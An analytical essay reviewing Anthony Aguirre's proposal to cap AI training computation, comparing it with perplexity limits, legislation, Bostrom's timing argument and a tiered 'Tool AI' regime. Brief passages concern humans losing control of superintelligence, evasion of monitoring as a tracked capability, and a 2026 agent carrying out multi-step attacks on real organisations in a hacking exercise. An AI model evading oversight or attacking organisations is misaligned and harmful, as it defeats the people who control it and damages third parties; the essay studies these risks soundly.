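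A fixed cap would still slow AI progress a lot. Without one, training computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, which together are equivalent to a fifteenfold increase in computation. Under a fixed cap, only the threefold gain is left, and a fifteenfold increase takes about two and a half years (log 15 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5). Progress would therefore continue at roughly 40% of its present pace. To stop progress entirely, the agency would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. Aguirre's plan lets the agency lower the cap from September 2024 to make up for better algorithms.

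It is unclear whether methods would keep improving threefold under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past gains to two changes, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use and a better balance between model size and data. The gains depend heavily on scale: in a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If new ideas also need large runs to be useful, a cap would slow progress, but I would not count on this, because all of Aguirre's caps are far above 10^16 FLOP. Automation could have the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI may take over algorithm research early, and that a cap on the size of each run doesn't limit the number of small experiments. If progress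 comes in jumps, a fixed timetable of cuts would be too strict for years and then suddenly too lax.

By Aguirre's figures, chips also get about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. Combined with a 2.5-fold yearly gain from better methods, this means the same money buys about 3.6 times as much effective computation each year. At that rate, the time a gaming card at the same price would need to match a 10^25 FLOP training run from 2023 would in principle fall from 960 years to one by about 2029. In practice, one card has far too little memory to train such a model, but an agency that at first monitored five companies would move toward having to monitor people who own gaming cards.

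### Ways around a cap, and its dangers

In 2023 Aguirre granted that people might build SGPAI by connecting many smaller networks, each under the cap. He thought such a system would probably be easier to manage than one giant network, if its designers made it possible to follow. The accounting rules in the 2025 revision go further by counting every computation that could have changed a given output, back to the last point at which a person made a significant change. The total for a small model that learned from a large model's answers therefore includes the large model's training. This closes a loophole, but the rule is hard to apply when AI writes much of the code and text used to build the next model, because somebody would have to trace all of that and decide which human edits were significant.

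The custodian would watch only clusters with fast links, because training a large model currently requires them. If developers learned to train over slow links, 32 clusters just under the 2025 threshold could together reach 10^27 FLOP by running at full speed for a year.

China could get around American controls altogether. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 is at least as big as Epoch AI's previous top-ranked site, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, Horinger has that of at least 49,000 H100s. At a third of full speed, it could do 10^25 FLOP in about a week and 10^27 in about two years. The US could carry out the first half of Aguirre's plan through NVIDIA and its suppliers, but it couldn't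 impose a global cap on China this way.

Other critics doubt that computation is the right thing to limit. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that its relation to risk is uncertain and changes fast, and that small new models often beat large old ones. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Aguirre cites, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The case for a filter doesn't by itself justify a cap, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter only has to run some unnecessary tests, whereas a cap forbids the model. The best argument for a cap is that governments can apply it before a system exists, while they can test a system only after somebody has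 built it. That advantage would justify forbidding many harmless models if Aguirre is right about losing control, but very few if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary safeguards will be enough.

Another concern is the power the scheme would give governments. The custodian would see only how much computation a cluster did, not its data or models, but could switch the cluster off. Aguirre concedes that within a country this looks a lot like nationalising computation, but replies that it is far safer than a government merging with AI companies to own the superhuman system itself. He would also divide control among M custodians, N of whom must agree before a computation continues. Any M − N + 1 of them could then stop it, so if four of five must agree, any two have a veto. This makes it hard for one government to exempt itself, but it also lets any two governments shut down a third's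 data centres, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### What lawmakers and companies have proposed since

The laws passed since 2023 mostly use computation as Heim and Koessler recommend. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, from 2025, applies above 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. None of these forbids a training run, but they show that legislators will write a FLOP threshold into law. The thresholds are still practical because few models exceed them. Epoch AI projects only about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

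The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants far stricter limits. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's last cap and a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. It would also monitor clusters equal to more than 16 H100s and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Without that restriction on research, a cap would have to be lowered every year to remain effective. But governments would then have to police research as well as chips, and much of the appeal of Aguirre's plan is that it avoids this.

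OpenAI has proposed limiting capability instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th token that actually comes next in a text of n tokens, then

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p_i, and perplexity = e^loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.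 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards before each step up.

A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would account for better algorithms, because a more efficient model would reach the limit with less computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to computation for a similar reason. But the limit would be harder to enforce, because chips can count their operations but can't measure how well a model predicts text. Inspectors would have to run the model on text it had never seen, which requires the access to models that Aguirre said his proposal wouldn't need. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits words into more tokens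 than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and makes its models look closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character would largely fix that.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raises more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it misses whatever models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first. Developers could also make the loss look worse while barely harming the model. A limit would also push them towards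 more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment; Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Aguirre's training cap handles Kaplan's first and last points better, because it counts reinforcement learning along with all other training computation. It handles algorithmic progress worse. A workable limit would probably combine a cap on computation, which outsiders can verify, with capability tests that show when the cap has become too loose. The companies' proposals have a different weakness, because so far they rely on the companies to bind themselves.

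### Whether anyone would accept a limit

Aguirre says that closing the Gate "accords with what the public actually wants". American polls give him some support. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. But a person can think so without wanting a UN agency to license American data centres. A global cap would also need support from regions with different attitudes to AI. Ipsos found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI and people in Asia and Latin America more excited.

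Aguirre's proposed treaty would need the US and China first. After a summit in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. This is more than Aguirre could have pointed to in 2023, and talks about incidents are a reasonable place for rivals to start. But his treaty would require both governments to let an international agency refuse permission to their own largest data centres, and nothing they have announced comes close to that.

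## What to build instead, and how the paper became "Keep the Future Human"

Governments would accept a limit on AI more readily if they had to give up little. Aguirre argues in the 2023 paper that they would give up little, because people can get nearly everything they want from AI without going outside the Gate. When he wrote, most firms had hardly begun to use GPT-4. In the March 2025 revision, he quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a larger one.

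Narrow systems can also be superhuman while using far less computation than a cap would allow. One example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, for which two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre puts its training computation at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's. That is probably too low for the 2020 version, which DeepMind trained for about eleven days on 128 processor cores. At full speed they could have done about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the true ratio is more like one to several thousand. Even that much computation is well below every proposed cap.

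Aguirre would handle tasks that need both breadth and skill by joining modest systems into a larger one whose parts exchange messages that people can read. Eric Drexler had proposed replacing a single general agent with many specialised services. David Dalrymple's version separates the part that models the world from the parts that make plans and check them, and Connor Leahy wants systems that reason in steps a person could follow. Such a system might do most of what people want from SGPAI, though no single component would be close to SGPAI.

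Each component in a long chain has to be very reliable, though. Aguirre points out that if each of twenty steps succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). A readable system also takes more engineering than one huge network, so firms have little reason to build it unless something rules the huge network out, which Aguirre expects the caps to do. But the caps also limit the modular systems he recommends, because his 2025 accounting rules count the computation behind every component. Ten separately trained networks of 10^26 FLOP each would together reach the 10^27 cap.

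In 2025 he asks whether people could manage such tools and answers "a clear...maybe". The risks he has in mind are that criminals could get expert help with weapons, machines could impersonate people in scams and political debate, workers could lose jobs or pay, and personalised content could manipulate its audience. His remedies include restrictions on releasing powerful models publicly, laws against impersonation, a basic income, and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. He also uses the risk to jobs to argue for the Gate. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as AI takes over more parts of each job, then collapse once it can replace the whole worker. A Gate in the right place would preserve the wage gains and prevent the collapse, though nobody knows where on that curve the 2023 frontier lay.

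### What people want superhuman AI for

Aguirre sorts the nine benefits that enthusiasts expect from SGPAI by how dangerous they are. He regards three as almost purely good: curing disease, reversing ageing, and clean energy from sources such as fusion. Another four could do enormous good or harm: human upgrades and designer organisms, molecular nanotechnology, uploaded minds, and exotic physics or space technology. He argues that any of these four would be extremely hard for people to manage if a machine suddenly produced it.

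The remaining two are superhuman advice and superhuman planning. Aguirre thinks both are euphemisms for AI telling people what to do. A person who can't follow an adviser's reasoning can't tell whether the adviser could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite.

The sorting is useful because it shows how few of the nine are reasons to hurry. It is a bit generous to the first group, since a cure for ageing would also be available to dictators. The list also omits economic growth, which is a large gap. Aguirre discusses productivity separately, as something companies want. But growth might well be a poor country's main reason to want powerful AI, and any global cap would need that country's consent too.

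For the three good ones, Aguirre would give better tools to the scientists we already have. He says physics has plenty of nuclear physicists and doesn't need an artificial one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues the opposite in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and thinks they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei accepts that experiments and clinical trials take time, but he argues that much of the progress comes from a small number of broad discoveries, such as gene editing, that a few talented people made and could often have made years earlier. If so, more talent would lead to more discoveries of this kind.

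How much medicine would lose under a cap depends on whether it is short of ideas or short of trials. If trials are the bottleneck, SGPAI would add little to what good tools can do, and Aguirre is right that the loss would be small. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions absorb technology slowly supports him on this point, although it weakens his argument about the danger. The loss would be much larger if ideas are the bottleneck.

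Mathematics has no clinical trials, so the open problems that AI solved in 2026 are a hard test for the claim that people need only tools inside the Gate. Suppose that training the systems that solved them took about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure estimated above for the largest runs. That is 500 times the cap of 10^25 FLOP that Aguirre suggested in 2023. With methods improving threefold a year, bringing the same ability under the cap would take

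log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years,

which means about 2032. Under the 2025 cap of 10^27 the wait would be about a year and a half. Both waits would be longer if the cap also slowed the improvement in methods. On the other hand, a specialised system might need less computation. Aguirre suggests spending half of a computation budget on general training and the other half on a narrow range of tasks, and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, suits that approach well.

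So the 2023 claim is false if it means people would have had the same results by now under a cap. They would probably have got them some years later, and whether that matters depends on how much they would have lost by waiting.

### The case against waiting

Aguirre argues that even for benefits that only SGPAI can provide, rushing would be a much worse mistake than waiting. People can still have those benefits if they wait until they can build it safely, but they may have no future in which to enjoy them if they rush and lose control. He admits that cures for disease will take longer and calls this "a real cost", but says that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards."

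That "almost" leaves out many people, since about 60 million die every year and a cure that arrives in 2050 won't help those who die in 2040. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known, now centres an argument about timing on these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and argues that building superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

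His analysis takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means that it counts only what happens to people who already exist. A simple version goes like this. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as twenty-year-olds. If p is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97%.

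Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The calculation behind that figure values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one and ignores the option of launching later. His fuller models let safety improve with time, discount distant years and give less value to each extra year of life. He still finds that high risks are often worth taking, and that giving extra weight to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier.

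The choice of date depends mostly on how fast the risk is falling. If a share m of people die each year and a year of safety work cuts the risk by d, then more of the people alive today survive with a year's delay when

(1 − m) × (1 − p + d) > 1 − p, or roughly d > m × (1 − p).

At present m is about 0.75%. If the risk is 20%, waiting a year is better as long as the year's work lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. A cut to 19% would justify the wait, but a cut to 19.5% would not. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. That makes sense if researchers learn fastest about a system's safety when they can study the system itself. Aguirre rejects this order of events, in which developers build the system first and decide about its safety afterwards.

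On a person-affecting view, then, a ban with no end date is hard to defend, because safety work would have to keep reducing the risk at that rate year after year. The result changes if future generations count. A catastrophe would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few decades would affect them very little, so even a small cut in the risk would be worth a long wait. Bostrom acknowledged this when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, explaining that he had left out the question of what timing would minimise existential risk and that an overall judgement would have to include it. The conflict was not new to him, since *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, includes the same point that the interests of people now alive favour speed.

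The comparison with surgery has other problems. A patient normally consents to an operation, but here a handful of companies would be operating on eight billion people. The comparison also assumes that there is no gentler treatment, and Aguirre thinks that better tools are one. If those tools halved the death rate, waiting would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points a year. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in Bostrom's paper, and in a recent one by Amodei, "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is thinking of future generations but also worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

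Delay could also endanger future generations as well as people alive now. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that a superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases, so a delay leaves the world exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) support Aguirre's case for delay. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes, so AI accounts for more than half. These are one philosopher's guesses, but few people who share Aguirre's fears about control would put the risk from AI lower.

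McAleese also mentions a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers can jump to a much more powerful system when it ends. Unlike a pause that simply expires, Aguirre's plan partly deals with this, because the agency could raise the cap gradually.

### From closing the Gates to Tool AI

The January 2024 revision kept the original title. Aguirre made larger changes that September, shortening the main title to "Close the Gates" and putting "keep the future human" in the subtitle. He also made runaway self-improvement a separate step in the argument, added licensing to the plan, and included Ashby's law and the table of missing abilities.

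By March 2025, when he published the last revision, he had a programme for what to build as well as a case for stopping.

| Part of the argument | November 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine motives, and power as a tenth | Included | Nearly unchanged |
| Case for waiting | Included | Kept, with the cost in slower cures admitted |
| What to prevent | SGPAI | Superintelligence, and AGI that developers can't show to be safe |
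| Means | Limits on computation | Limits on computation, liability and tiered regulation |
| International body | New UN agency | New agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| What to build | AI inside the Gate | Tool AI, with new public institutions |

The most important change is that Aguirre now takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the danger in systems that are strong in all three. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at its task but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 is general but can't do much by itself. Tool AI lacks at least one of the three properties, or comes with a guarantee that people can control it. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof that, for example, the off switch works.

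This definition is better than a line drawn at the 2023 frontier because it is based on what makes a system dangerous, but it is harder to apply. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others, and that a very capable system that only answers questions may be easy to turn into one that acts. Customers will often want that change, since an assistant that books a flight is more useful than one that only recommends it.

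He would first use the courts to discourage the combination. Developers of systems strong in all three would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness, as the law already requires of people who handle explosives or keep wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim full damages from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability, where the victim has to prove fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, well below the computation caps or safe.

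Legislators could pass such a liability law fairly quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and after the worst catastrophes there would be nobody to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to large-scale risks and wants regulation to handle them.

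The regulation has five tiers. Systems strong in none of the three properties have no requirements. Those strong in one may need a safety case before release, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Those strong in two need registration before training and independent audits before release. Those strong in all three need approval before training. Before release, they also need an off switch that nobody can remove and a guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level. Anything over the caps is prohibited until countries agree to raise them.

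By Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong in one property and o3 in two. The leading agents of 2026 are very probably strong in all three. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, carried out multi-step attacks on real organisations in the British hacking exercise. METR's review suggests that Anthropic could not currently give the required guarantee for its models. Closing the Gate would now require some firms to give up agents they already use, whereas in 2023 Aguirre was asking people to give up something they had never had.

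Aguirre intends his positive programme to make up for such losses. He proposes that the US government run an Apollo project for trustworthy AI instead of a "Manhattan project" to build AGI. The project would secure chips, develop proofs of safety and rewrite vulnerable software. Public or nonprofit developers could build AI too, and a state fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay the public a dividend. He also imagines people using a system that combines the views of millions of residents to "talk to a city". Some of these ideas are much more developed than others. Proofs about short programs already exist, but Aguirre calls extending them to AI itself very ambitious, and a guarantee of control may depend on that extension.

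"Keep the Future Human" keeps much of the old ending. Aguirre compares building SGPAI to the last time people shared the Earth with other minds that could speak and make tools, 40,000 years ago, when the Neanderthals died out. Early on he wrote that this was "probably" at least partly our doing, but in 2025 he dropped the "probably". He also replaced "Not now, perhaps not ever" with a call to keep the future human. Elsewhere in the revision, though, he allows that people might one day decide to let machines run the world, if they became convinced that the machines would do it better and treat us well.

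The acknowledgements changed as well. Aguirre originally wrote the essay without generative AI, but for the last revision he used Claude and ChatGPT to do some editing and look for weaknesses. He also added that his opinions are compatible with the Future of Life Institute's position. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Yoshua Bengio signed this one too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The two conditions are close to those Aguirre set in 2023, but the statement covers superintelligence and not AGI, so people can sign it without giving up the agents they use at work.
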